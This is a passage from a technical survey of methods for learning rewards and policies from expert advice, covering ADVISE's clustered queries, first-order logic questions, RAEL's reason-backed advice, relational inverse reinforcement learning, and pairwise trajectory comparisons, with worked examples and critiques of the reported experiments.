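min q(j, a) − max q(j, a′) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ,

where a runs over the preferred actions and a′ over the avoided ones. The margin δⱼ is a number that the expert can set, and ζⱼ is a slack variable, which measures how far the gap exceeds that margin. Comparing the worst preferred action with the best avoided one covers all the pairs, so two preferred actions and three avoided ones amount to six inequalities. The order within each set stays open.

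The value q(j, a) differs slightly from Q\*(j, a). It is the total reward for taking action a in state j and then behaving as the demonstrator does, rather than as well as possible. This makes q a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the learner can find them by linear programming, a standard way to maximise a sum subject to linear inequalities. The program is (leaving out a constant factor):

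maximise −Σ |r(i)| + λₜ Σ ξᵢ + λₐ Σ ζⱼ, subject to

- q(i, demonstrated action) − q(i, a) ≥ ξᵢ, for every state i and every other action a
- q(j, a) − q(j, a′) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ, for every state j with advice, every preferred a and every avoided a′
- ζⱼ ≥ 0, and no reward larger in size than a fixed limit.

The first term of the sum favours rewards that are zero in most states. Of the other two, one favours a wide gap between demonstrated actions and their alternatives, and the other favours a wide gap between preferred and avoided actions. The weights λₜ and λₐ set how much the demonstrations and the advice count.

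The slack for demonstrations, ξᵢ, may be negative, so the learner can treat a demonstrated action as a mistake, with a penalty of λₜ per unit. The slack for advice, ζⱼ, may not be negative. With δⱼ = 0, as in Kunapuli and colleagues' experiments, the learner can depart from the advice only as far as treating a preferred action and an avoided one as equally good. For demonstrations to be able to override the advice, the expert has to set δⱼ below zero. At −0.5, for example, a preferred action may turn out worse than an avoided one by up to 0.5. Kunapuli and colleagues also mention dropping the condition ζⱼ ≥ 0.

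A little advice can make up for very bad demonstrations. In one test, the agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right by moving north, east or north-east, and the demonstrator moved at random. From the demonstrations alone, the learner could only find a reward of zero everywhere. With nine pieces of advice, which preferred north-east on the nine diagonal squares before the goal, it found a reasonable reward. Advice also helped in states that the demonstrator never visited. A good demonstrator avoids danger, so the learner gets no examples of what to do near it.

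Kunapuli and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm than missing advice. They used a related kind of advice, in which the expert prefers some states to others, and either removed or altered a tenth of the states in the expert's sets. The learner could recover some of the missing advice from good demonstrations.

Each piece of action advice covered only one state. The expert gave 37 pieces of advice for a driving task with 400 states and 45 for a traffic-light task with 256. The expert also had to guess what the learner didn't know.

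### How ADVISE chooses its questions

Odom and Natarajan argue that an expert who has to guess will often volunteer broad trends that the demonstrations already show. Their algorithm, ADVISE, picks the questions itself and asks about groups of states:

1. It estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. A small extra count for every action gives unvisited states a distribution too.
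2. It groups states with similar action frequencies into clusters by k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
3. It learns a first reward and policy from the demonstrations alone.
4. It scores the uncertainty of each state as U(s) = w·F(s) + (1 − w)·G(s). F is the entropy of the demonstrated actions, G is the entropy of the learned policy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.
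5. It adds up the scores in each cluster and asks the expert about the cluster with the highest total.
6. It applies the preferred and avoided sets in the answer to every state in the cluster, solves the linear program again, and returns to step 4 until it has used up its budget of questions.

F is high where the demonstrator was inconsistent or seldom went. It stays fixed throughout, while G changes with every answer. ADVISE computes G by applying the usual exponential model, with β = 1, to the learned Q-values.

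Odom and Natarajan define a cluster's uncertainty as the average over its states, but their pseudocode uses the sum, and the two can lead to different questions. If one cluster has 20 states with a score of 0.3 each and another has 3 states with a score of 1 each, the learner asks about the small cluster when it uses the average and the large one when it uses the sum (6 against 3). The sum seems better if the aim is to settle as many states as possible with each question.

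The clustering relies on the demonstrator making the same mistake in similar states. Odom and Natarajan give the example of a driver who rolls through one stop sign and so probably rolls through most of them. One answer can correct this habit. But a consistent mistake is hard to find, because entropy measures inconsistency, not error. If the driver never stops at stop signs, F is close to zero there, and G may be low too once the learner has found a reward that explains the habit. The driver also behaves the same way at stop signs and green lights, so clustering by behaviour alone could group them together. Odom and Natarajan note that the clustering could also use information about the states, when it is available.

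Unvisited states are another weak point because they all have the same uniform distribution after step 1, so they tend to end up in one cluster even when their right actions differ. Kunapuli and colleagues found advice especially useful in these states. In the ADVISE experiments, the demonstrator took a random action about a tenth of the time so that the demonstrations covered the state space.

### Answers that cover more states and rank fewer actions

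Odom and Natarajan claim that advice is more expressive than a label because an answer covers many states and can leave some actions unranked, such as steering at the yellow light. An expert who finds two actions equally good can also put both in the preferred set.

The experiments test only the effect of wider coverage. The learner that asked about single states also received advice, so no comparison measures what the sets add to a plain label.

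There is some indirect evidence from robotics that sets help. In *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025), a simulated teacher corrected a robot's movements in four simulated tasks. The learner treated each correction as the centre of a ball of acceptable actions instead of as an exact target. With accurate corrections, it succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, about the same as diffusion policy (96 per cent), a strong method that copies the exact action. With random noise in the corrections, it succeeded in 93 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for diffusion policy and 80 per cent for a variant designed for corrupted data.

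However, the shape of the set has to suit the type of answer. When the teacher indicated only the direction in which to change a movement, the learner never succeeded with a ball-shaped set, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with a cone-shaped one. The learner drew the sets itself in these tests. It would not have to guess them if an expert named the acceptable actions.

### What the experiments found

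Odom and Natarajan's 2015 pilot did not yet include the clustering. The learner asked about single states in a small grid with obstacles, and the demonstrator moved at random in two key states. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent reached the goal.

| Pieces of advice | Most uncertain states | Random states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 9.9 |

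With demonstrations alone, the agent won 0.8 per cent of its games. Choosing uncertain states helped only after ten pieces of advice, and with up to five it did slightly worse than choosing at random. This is possibly because a single wrong move on the way to the goal can lose the game, so correcting some bad states helps little until the learner has corrected the rest.

The full version of ADVISE, from 2016, faced four tasks:

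- crossing a 5 × 5 grid without entering a square with an obstacle
- sailing across a lake, on a 5 × 5 grid with two wind conditions
- setting the lights at two road junctions to keep waiting times short
- flying a real drone past three waypoints in the right order.

The demonstrator made systematic errors in certain states. Odom and Natarajan compared clustered advice with demonstrations alone, advice on single uncertain states, and advice on randomly chosen states. In the grid, sailing and traffic tasks, clustered advice did best and improved performance with fewer questions. In the drone task, where 40 per cent of the demonstrations were noisy, the only comparison was with demonstrations alone, and advice made the drone more reliable.

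None of the baselines used questions about randomly chosen clusters, so the experiments don't show how much the order of the questions contributed. The experiments also count a question about a whole cluster as one question, the same as a question about a single state, although a person might not answer both instantly as a program does.

Odom and Natarajan also measured how often the clustering grouped a state with others that have the same best action. In each cluster, they counted the states with the most common best action as correctly placed and the rest as misplaced, so the lowest possible score is one divided by the number of actions.

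| Task | States | Correctly grouped | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 | 94.2% | 25% |
| Sailing | 50 | 91.3% | 33.3% |
| Traffic lights | 256 | 69.58% | 6.3% |

The traffic figure is far above its minimum, but about 78 of the 256 states would still receive the wrong advice if the learner asked about every cluster. Even so, clustered advice beat the other methods in the traffic domain.

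### Coverage against accuracy

Suppose a cluster has 20 states and braking is right in 18 of them. The answer "prefer braking" gives the learner 18 right labels and 2 wrong ones. Asking about each state separately would give 20 right labels but take 20 questions.

Whether the single answer helps depends on what the learner would have done without it. If the learner would have acted correctly in 12 of the 20 states, the answer raises that number to 18, but if it would have acted correctly in 19, the answer lowers it to 18. When all states matter equally, an answer for a cluster helps only if the share of states it fits is higher than the learner's current accuracy there. This is a good reason to ask about uncertain clusters first.

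States rarely matter equally, though. If the two exceptions are next to a pit, the harm from their wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of the 18 right ones. The demonstrations can't correct the wrong labels, because ADVISE keeps the condition ζⱼ ≥ 0 and advice stays binding unless δⱼ is negative. Smaller clusters contain fewer exceptions, but the learner needs more questions to cover the same states.

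Odom and Natarajan tested this trade-off on the grid and sailing tasks by deliberately making the clusters worse. They first replaced the k-means clusters with ideal ones, in which all the states in a cluster call for the same advice, and then moved some states into the wrong clusters. At a cluster quality of 50 per cent, half the states received wrong advice. In both tasks, performance fell as cluster quality fell, and because the expert made no mistakes, the loss came from the grouping alone.

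The same trade-off appears in interactive reinforcement learning, where the learner already has a reward function and uses advice only to learn faster. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021), the learner stored each recommended action and reused it in other states of the same cluster. The adviser judged only the current state, whereas the ADVISE expert answers for the whole cluster. When balancing a pole on a cart, the learner reached its final performance about 100 episodes sooner than when it used each piece of advice only once. But the method used only three clusters for the cart and four for a robot navigating a room, and Nguyen and colleagues warned that reusing advice for long with so few clusters would produce many wrong actions.

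Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, counted how often the learner reused stored advice. In the cart task, it did so 18 times when the state had to match exactly, 6,032 times with clusters, and about 28,000 times with a learned measure of similarity. With a simulated four-legged robot, no state ever recurred exactly, so advice could be reused only by sharing it between similar states. Looser matching helped the robot early in training, but later it kept bringing back unsuitable actions, and the learner never settled on a good policy. This may be because, as in the 20-state example, an answer that fits most of a group stops helping and starts to do harm as the learner's own accuracy rises.

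### Letting the expert reject a group

An ADVISE expert who receives a mixed cluster must give the most representative answer and cannot reply that the states don't belong together. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, study questions that allow such a reply. The learner describes a region and asks whether all the cases in it have a certain label. A "no" means that the region is mixed or has the other label, and it adds no wrong labels to the data.

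In the earlier problem of labelling n points in a plane, an unknown straight line divides the points into positive and negative. The learner draws two lines that split the points into four regions, each with about a quarter of them. The unknown line crosses each of these two lines at most once, so it misses at least one region, and all the points in that region share a label. The learner can find such a region with at most eight questions, by asking about both labels in each of the four regions. It labels that quarter of the points and repeats the process with the rest. Labelling a million points this way takes roughly 400 questions, instead of up to a million single labels.

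More generally, Kontonis and colleagues proved that on the order of d log n questions are enough, where d measures the complexity of the possible labelling rules. They also proved that the regions need not be much more complex than the rules. Their result assumes an expert who makes no errors, and it concerns labels, not rewards. To answer "yes" truthfully, a person must also be sure about every case in the region, which may be harder than naming the best action for most of them.

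### An expert who is always right

Odom and Natarajan also assumed that their expert was always correct. The simulated expert knew the best action in every state and preferred the action that was best in the most states in the cluster. They acknowledge that a person might answer differently, for instance by giving more weight to important states.

People make mistakes even about single states. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bases its figures for realistic advisers on an earlier trial in which people recommended the right action 94.87 per cent of the time in a simple task, driving a car up a hill. At about that rate, 20 separate questions give 19 right labels on average, and the errors are scattered. One answer for the 20-state cluster gives 18 right labels 95 per cent of the time and at most 2 otherwise. The average is still about 17, which is very good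 for one question, but a single mistake mislabels nearly the whole group. These figures also assume that people are as accurate about groups as about single states, which experiments with simulated experts cannot show.

An expert could guard against some of these errors by stating where an answer applies. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser gives a rule along with each action and can later add exceptions to it. For language models, *RLVF* (2024) reports that existing training methods lead a model to apply general feedback in cases where it shouldn't. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns each lasting correction to a coding agent into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions.

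ADVISE has no such description to offer the expert. Its clusters are only lists of states with similar demonstrated behaviour, although Odom and Natarajan introduce it with a question about any yellow light at any junction. A program can check every state on the list, but a person would first have to work out what the states have in common. Odom and Natarajan propose relational techniques as the next step, to make the advice more expressive. They write that their clusters only approximate an underlying structure that relational techniques could use more faithfully.

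## Researchers as experts: questions written in first-order logic

With first-order logic, the learner can state the shared conditions in its question, supplying the description that ADVISE's clusters lack. *Actively Interacting with Experts* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) presents a system that composes such questions itself.

### Predicates, variables and conjunctions

First-order logic describes a situation by its objects and the relations between them. A constant names a particular object, while a variable, such as X, can stand for any object. A predicate names a property or a relation. For example, student(Y) is true if Y is a student, and paper(P, X) is true if X is an author of paper P. Expressions like these are called atoms, and a literal is an atom or its negation. A conjunction joins literals with ∧ ("and") and is true if all of them are true.

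Odom and Natarajan's example comes from a university, where the learner has to predict who advises whom:

prof(X) ∧ student(Y) ∧ paper(P, X) ∧ paper(P, Y).

In words, X is a professor, Y is a student, and they have written a paper together. When asked which label they prefer for such a pair, the expert replies that the professor probably advises the student.

The answer covers every professor and student for whom some paper P makes the conjunction true. If a university has 20 professors and 100 students, and 150 of the 2,000 possible pairs have written a paper together, one answer covers all 150. It will also cover next year's students, who couldn't be on a list of this year's pairs.

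The relational query about the yellow light can take the same form:

car(A) ∧ light(L) ∧ yellow(L) ∧ approaching(A, L) ∧ vehicle(V) ∧ closeBehind(V, A).

### What the expert may reply

Odom and Natarajan define a relational query as a conjunction of literals that picks out the examples the advice applies to. The expert responds with a set of preferred labels and a set of avoided labels. Advice is a series of these queries and their responses.

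The expert may leave both sets empty if the query is incomprehensible or if the examples it covers don't belong together. An ADVISE expert didn't have this option. But the learner gains nothing from an empty response, and the expert has wasted time on the question. The expert also can't reply that the question would make sense with one more condition.

A preference need not hold in every case. For example, some professors write papers with students they don't advise. The learner is supposed to weigh the expert's answer against its data.

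### How the learner composes a question

Odom and Natarajan illustrate the need for good questions with a cardiologist in California who advises on data from one county in Wisconsin. If asked for general advice, the cardiologist might say that extremely high blood pressure leads to heart attacks, which the data already show. It is more useful to ask about pressure that is high but not extreme, because the county's data are misleading in that range. The cardiologist cannot know this, so the learner has to identify the range.

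It does so with relational regression trees. Each branching point in such a tree tests a logical condition, such as whether X and Y have written a paper together, and each leaf holds a number. The learner adds up the numbers from many trees to get a total ψ(x) for example x, and converts it into a probability that the label is true:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ(x))).

It builds the trees one at a time by a method called boosting, in which each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. The error is I − P, where I is 1 if the data give the label as true and 0 otherwise. The learner then goes through these steps:

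1. It fits trees to the noisy training data.
2. It scores each example by the entropy of the predicted label.
3. It fits a second set of trees, this time to the scores. Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction, and the examples that satisfy it have similar scores.
4. It ranks the conjunctions by their learned weights and puts the top ones to the expert, up to a number agreed in advance.
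5. It trains again on the data and the answers together.

Step 3 replaces the clustering in ADVISE. Most relations are false for most pairs of objects, so Odom and Natarajan thought grouping examples by predicted labels might not work well.

A regression tree normally stores the average score of the examples in a leaf, whereas ADVISE's pseudocode used the total. The ranking therefore probably favours leaves with high average scores over leaves that cover many examples.

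As in ADVISE, entropy can miss systematic errors in the data, because the learner may not be uncertain where they occur. *Learning Probabilistic Logic Models with Human Advice* (Odom, Khot and Natarajan, 2015) had already warned of this, and it also points out that the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the size of the state space.

### Weighing an answer against the data

The learner combines data and advice by a method from Odom, Khot and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning*. For each example and label, let n_t be the number of pieces of advice that prefer the label and n_f the number that avoid it. The learner maximises the usual log-likelihood of the data plus a reward for agreeing with the advice, λ · ψ(x) · (n_t − n_f). Differentiating with respect to ψ(x) gives the value that the next tree has to fit:

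Δ(x) = I − P + λ(n_t − n_f).

Setting λ = (1 − α)/α and multiplying by α turns this into a weighted sum:

α · Δ(x) = α(I − P) + (1 − α)(n_t − n_f).

Advice that doesn't apply to an example leaves both counts at zero, and contradictory advice cancels out. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018) gives an example with two rules for driving on a motorway. The first ranks moving right above staying in lane when a faster car is on the right. The second ranks moving left or staying in lane above moving right when the police have stopped someone in the right lane. The table shows n_t − n_f for each action.

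| Situation | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule applies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster car on the right | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Police stop in the right lane | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | 0 | 0 |

When both rules apply, the advice pushes the car to the left, although the first rule never mentions that action.

The 2015 paper defines α inconsistently. In the derived formula, α is the weight of the data, but in the algorithm listing it is the weight of the advice, and according to the discussion, a large α makes the model rely too much on the advice. Odom and Natarajan used α = 0.25 in their 2016 experiments, so the expert's answers had either three times the weight of the data or a third of it.

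This makes a real difference to whether the data can overrule the expert. Write w for the weight of the advice, and suppose that one piece of advice prefers a label which a share q of the covered examples have in the data. The learner stops adjusting its prediction for the group when the average of the weighted sum is zero, which happens at

P = q + w/(1 − w).

For w = 0.25, P is q plus one third. The learner then follows the expert if more than a sixth of the examples have the preferred label, and otherwise follows the data. For w = 0.75, the formula gives a value above 3, which is impossible for a probability. Each new tree pushes P closer to 1, and with enough trees the learner follows the expert regardless of the data. The same is true for any w of one half or more. Odom and colleagues found that values of α from 0.25 to 0.75 all worked reasonably well, but they used good advice and left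 noisy advice to later work.

Their experiments do show why the learner should use the advice for every tree. In a driving simulator with a five-lane motorway, they trained it on the actions of a driver who made systematic mistakes, such as always keeping to the left lane. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless there were cars ahead. Without advice, the learner chose the right action 52.5 per cent of the time. Using the advice only as the first tree did not help (52.2 per cent), because the later trees fitted the bad driving and undid the effect of the advice. With the advice in every tree, accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent. All of this advice came before training began, and the researchers knew where they had put the mistakes.

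### Tests on five datasets

The 2016 system had to find the mistakes itself. Odom and Natarajan tested it on five datasets.

| Dataset | What the learner predicts | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Which actors worked under which director | Random or systematic |
| WebKB | Which web pages belong to university teachers | Random or systematic |
| UW | Which professors advise which students | Random or systematic |
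| Heart attacks (synthetic) | Risk of a heart attack, from blood pressure | Systematic |
| Driving | Stay in lane, move left or move right | Systematic |

For random noise, they added errors equal in number to 25 per cent of the positive examples. This affected far less than a quarter of the data, since negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones. For systematic noise, they mislabeled the examples in one region.

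They compared the system with a learner that received no advice and with one that asked randomly generated questions. With systematic noise, the questions the system chose usually helped from the start. Random questions helped gradually in the heart attack and WebKB data and almost not at all elsewhere. With random noise, every question the system chose improved accuracy in all three datasets. Random questions helped in IMDB and UW but left the WebKB model worse than it was without advice.

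The random-question baseline, which the ADVISE experiments lacked, shows that it matters which logical questions the learner asks. But the experiments don't compare logical questions with single labels or with ADVISE's clusters, so they don't measure how much the logic itself contributes.

Odom and Natarajan answered all the questions themselves, on the grounds that they knew the domains, so their results don't show whether other people could answer them. They also knew how the learner would use each answer, which a cardiologist would not. They judged the questions to be concise and left user studies to future work.

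### Questions with no good answer

In the driving task, a common random question was what to do when there are cars on the left, on the right and in front. Odom and Natarajan remark that this situation is rare in the data and that there is no obvious advice to give. The simulator makes the question harder to answer because it only allows staying in lane or moving left or right, so the expert can't choose braking, which most drivers would want to do.

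Another example is the question "Is a student advised by a professor?" The query behind it, prof(X) ∧ student(Y), covers every possible pair of professor and student. The natural answer is yes, but if each of the 100 students at the invented university has one adviser, that answer is right for only 100 of the 2,000 pairs, and the learner starts to predict advisers everywhere.

The English sentence has two readings. The expert takes it to mean that students generally have some professor as their adviser, which is true. The learner applies the answer to every pair of professor and student. To answer correctly, the expert would have to prefer "not advised by", which sounds like a denial that students have advisers at all. Adding the condition that the two have written a paper together brings the readings much closer.

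Odom and Natarajan use this example to explain how advice can make a model worse, as it did with random questions in WebKB. They gave the answers themselves and describe them as correct for the questions asked. If misreading the questions caused the harm, then even the system's designers misread them.

The best questions can also leave out something important. In the driving task, the top question was what to do when there is a car in the left lane, and the answer was to stay in the current lane. Whether staying is right depends on the road ahead, which the question doesn't mention. The advice in the 2015 experiment included that condition.

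People make the same mistake when they write rules from scratch. The 2018 rule about a faster car on the right is presumably meant to keep slower traffic out of the way. As written, it also applies while the faster car is alongside, when moving right would cause a crash.

### Letting the expert choose the conditions

The learner can also show the expert a single state and ask which of its features matter, rather than composing a conjunction for the expert to judge. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a system called RAEL (Relational Active Advice Elicitation). The expert names one or more preferred actions and can add the predicates that justify them, so the logical description is part of the answer rather than the question.

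Their example is from Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air. The learner is unsure what to do in a state with eight facts:

- two divers are visible (two facts)
- the submarine is deeper than each of them (two facts)
- it is to the right of each of them (two facts)
- it is facing left
- its oxygen is low.

The expert advises moving up and gives low oxygen as the reason. RAEL stores the pair ({oxygenLow}, {move up}) and then applies the advice whenever oxygen is low. Without the reason, it would keep all eight facts as conditions, and the advice would not apply if the submarine faced right or only one diver was in view. Dropping the other seven conditions extends the advice to as many as 128 combinations of those facts, and to scenes with no divers.

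This avoids some of the problems with composed questions. The expert sees a real situation, so the learner can't ask about an impossible one, and the expert can supply a condition that the learner would have missed. But the expert can only choose from the system's predicates. In a simple description of the game Kangaroo, with one predicate each for being on a ladder, to its left and to its right, the learner can't distinguish between a player one step to the left of a ladder and a player n steps to the left, or between postures, so an expert whose reason was the distance to the ladder could not express it.

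In each round, RAEL plays training games, fits relational trees to the action values, and then plays test games. It next asks the expert about the state with the highest policy entropy in the test games. During training, if a state satisfies the conditions of some advice, the learner follows that advice with a probability that can fall over time. It also raises the value of an action taken on advice until it exceeds the value of every other action by at least a small margin.

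Golivand and colleagues allowed three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest, and removed some of the dangers from both games. The table shows the average return (the total reward per game) after 300,000 training steps.

| Game | Questions | Actions only | Actions and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 3 | 51 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 5 | 40 | 110 |

The reasons made a large difference in Seaquest and hardly any in Kangaroo. Golivand and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures, so the four-point gap in Kangaroo could easily be due to chance. Three other learning methods scored 0 in Kangaroo after the same amount of training, and the best of them scored about 20 in Seaquest. That comparison mainly shows how quickly RAEL learns, because neural-network methods usually need millions of steps. In a third task, stacking blocks, advice on five states led to higher and steadier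 returns than no advice.

Golivand and colleagues also measured rule fidelity, the share of a set of reference rules that the learned policy follows. They had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write the reference rules. In Kangaroo with a monkey as the enemy, fidelity was 25 per cent without advice, 75 per cent with actions only, and 100 per cent with reasons. There were only four rules, so the policy learned with reasons followed just one more rule than the policy learned with actions only. In Seaquest, the figures were 21, 44 and 75 per cent.

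Fidelity may also partly measure whether the learner has retained what the expert told it. In Kangaroo, three answers with reasons took the policy from one reference rule to four, as one would expect if each answer had simply supplied one of the missing rules.

### A sensible rule that produced a loop

Advice can do harm even when it sounds obviously right. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her baby at the top of the screen. Without enemies, the learner found a nearly optimal policy by itself. Golivand and colleagues then gave it a rule in advance, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the value of that action to match. The kangaroo began climbing down the ladder so it could climb up again, and got stuck in this loop.

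This follows from the formula for Q\*, in which the value of stepping back onto a ladder includes γ times the highest value available there. Advice that inflates the value of going up therefore also makes stepping back onto the ladder look better. Potential shaping avoids this because it subtracts on the way down what it added on the way up, whereas the ladder rule only added value.

Rule fidelity did not detect the problem, possibly because it checks each rule separately and not their combined effect. With the ladder rule alone, the policy still followed all three reference rules for this simpler version of the game. Fidelity fell to two out of three only when Golivand and colleagues combined the rule with extra rewards.

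Golivand and colleagues conclude that advice should come on demand, when the learner is uncertain, and that giving none may be better in simple environments. Asking later reduces the risk of unneeded advice. But RAEL raises the values of actions taken on advice in much the same way, so an answer whose reason is too broad could presumably cause a similar loop.

### Learning a reward in logic

Neither of these systems infers a reward. The 2016 system learns to predict labels, and in the driving task it imitates a driver's actions. RAEL receives its reward from the game and uses the expert's advice to learn the values of actions. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that queries an expert for preferences as it works, but the aim is better and faster plans. The experiments with these systems are therefore only indirect evidence about reward learning.

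Other researchers have learned rewards in logical form, but from demonstrations. Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, introduced the first such method. It has four steps:

1. A relational classifier learns from the demonstrations to give each action a score q(s, a), with the demonstrated action highest.
2. The learner treats these scores as Q\*-values. It can then work backwards to the reward of each observed step, r = q(s, a) − γ · max q(s′, a′).
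3. It adds a number to all the scores in each state, chosen so that the resulting rewards take only a few distinct values. This is the freedom that potential shaping leaves open, and it doesn't change which action is best.
4. It fits a relational regression tree to the rewards.

Munzer and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with toy blocks, stacking them all in one tower and putting them all on the floor. When they fixed one block in place after training, so that the tower had to stand on it, the learner that had learned a reward adapted, but the one that had copied the policy did not. The logical form also let the reward carry over to larger problems. After training on four and five blocks, the learner produced successful plans for 15 blocks more than 95 per cent of the time, although 15 blocks have about 6.6 × 10¹³ possible states, compared with 501 for five blocks.

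The demonstrations had to include different numbers of blocks. When all the demonstrations for the floor task had four blocks, the learner usually found one of two rewards. One was high when exactly four blocks had nothing on top of them, and the other was high when no block lay on another. These conditions are equivalent with four blocks, so more four-block demonstrations could not have separated the two rewards. With five blocks, one can sit on another while the other three are on the floor, which leaves four blocks with nothing on top of them even though the task isn't finished.

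A relational query could separate them without any demonstration with five blocks. The demonstrator stops and waits once the task is finished, so the learner could ask about

block(X) ∧ block(Y) ∧ on(X, Y).

If asked whether the robot should wait whenever one block lies on another, an expert would reply "avoid waiting". That rules out the first reward, which, given five blocks, would have the robot stop while two of them are still stacked. The answer holds for any number of blocks, and a person could give it without seeing a list of states.

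Munzer and colleagues named active and interactive learning as a next step, but no published system appears to have used relational queries to learn a reward. The closest is probably *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes, 2017), in which a robot helps a person assemble a toolbox and learns how that person likes to work, for example with few parts lying around. The robot can propose its next step before acting, and the person confirms or corrects it. Each answer concerns one decision in one state, and the robot uses it to adjust its action values, not to learn a reward. In simulation, the robot made almost no mistakes after ten rounds of the toolbox task. It also learned the preferences when the simulated person did not correct 40 per cent of its errors. In a follow-up, *Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration*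 (2017), the robot asks only if it estimates a high risk of being wrong.

These robots show that a learner can get relational knowledge from ordinary answers. The person confirms one step with one particular block, and the learner uses a relational tree to extend the answer to other blocks. But the learner has to guess which conditions mattered, and a relational query would remove the need to guess by stating those conditions.

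The table shows how the pieces are spread over different systems.

| System | What it learns | Where the logic is | What the expert gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISE | A reward | Nowhere | Advice on a list of states |
| Odom and Natarajan, 2016 | Labels, or a driving policy | In the question | Preferred and avoided labels |
| RAEL | Action values, from a known reward | In the answer | Actions, with reasons |
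| Munzer and colleagues, 2015 | A reward | In the reward | Demonstrations |

Later research has continued on both sides of the gap. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (2020) again deals with a goal written in terms of variables instead of particular objects. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose questions to learn a reward, but they use comparisons. They target features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tell the person which features to attend to. In simulation, this targeting beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few queries.

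In principle, ADVISE's constraint could join the two sides if the learner applied it to all the states that satisfy a conjunction instead of all the states on a list. But ADVISE treats the reward of each state as a separate unknown, which is infeasible with 10¹³ states and impossible if the number of objects isn't fixed. The reward would itself have to be a logical rule, as in the work of Munzer and colleagues. Even then, the learner could check the constraint only on a sample of those states, and it might miss the rare ones where the expert's answer is wrong.

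## Simulated experts: comparing behaviours, reward functions and question types

Most systems that learn a reward from questions ask about the other kind of relation, between options. They usually show the expert two trajectories and ask which is better. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare two short runs from the same starting state, but their learner inferred a policy from the answers, not a reward. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward this way and searched the space of trajectories directly for informative pairs. That year, Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network as the reward function. Their learner took clips of its own behaviour and asked about pairs where it was very uncertain. Developers later adapted this method to language models.

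Bıyık points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) that a comparison carries much less information than a demonstration, which shows an action at every step. Researchers have tried to get more information from each answer by choosing pairs carefully, by comparing things other than trajectories, and by mixing comparisons with other types of questions.

### What one comparison rules out

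Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a drive, the seconds it saves and a score for comfort:

R(ξ) = w₁ · (seconds saved) + w₂ · (comfort).

In clip A the car goes through the yellow light, saving 6 seconds with a comfort score of 1. In clip B it stops gently, saving 1 second with a comfort score of 4. If w₁ is the weight on seconds saved and w₂ is the weight on comfort, B is at least as good as A when w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 6w₁ + w₂, or 3w₂ ≥ 5w₁. The line 3w₂ = 5w₁ runs through the origin and divides the plane of possible weights in two. If the expert picks B and makes no mistakes, the learner keeps the half where comfort counts for more. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the remaining part is called a half-space.

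The expert compares another pair and picks the clip that saves 5 more seconds but scores 2 points lower on comfort. This answer requires 5w₁ ≥ 2w₂. The grid shows which whole-number weights fit both answers, and which answer rules out the other weights.

| | w₁ = 1 | w₁ = 2 | w₁ = 3 | w₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w₂ = 4** | out (second) | fits | out (first) | out (first) |
| **w₂ = 3** | out (second) | out (first) | out (first) | out (first) |
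| **w₂ = 2** | fits | out (first) | out (first) | out (first) |
| **w₂ = 1** | out (first) | out (first) | out (first) | out (first) |

The two remaining points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), have the same ratio. They differ only in scale, which error-free comparisons cannot reveal.

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, an answer favours the weights on one side of the boundary without ruling out those on the other. B is better by 1 under the weights (1, 2) and worse by 2 under (1, 1), so at β = 1 the answer "B" multiplies the odds of (1, 2) over (1, 1) by about six.

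### Comparing reward functions

People who write reward functions by hand tend to try one, watch what the agent does, and revise it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this process into a series of questions. The learner offers several candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment.

In their example, an assistant buys plane tickets for a user called Alice. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, and she thinks the job is done. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight from the next set.

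An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's final reward function as evidence only about the training environment. It infers from her choice that the nonstop flight was the best flight there, but it infers nothing about how she feels about night flights.

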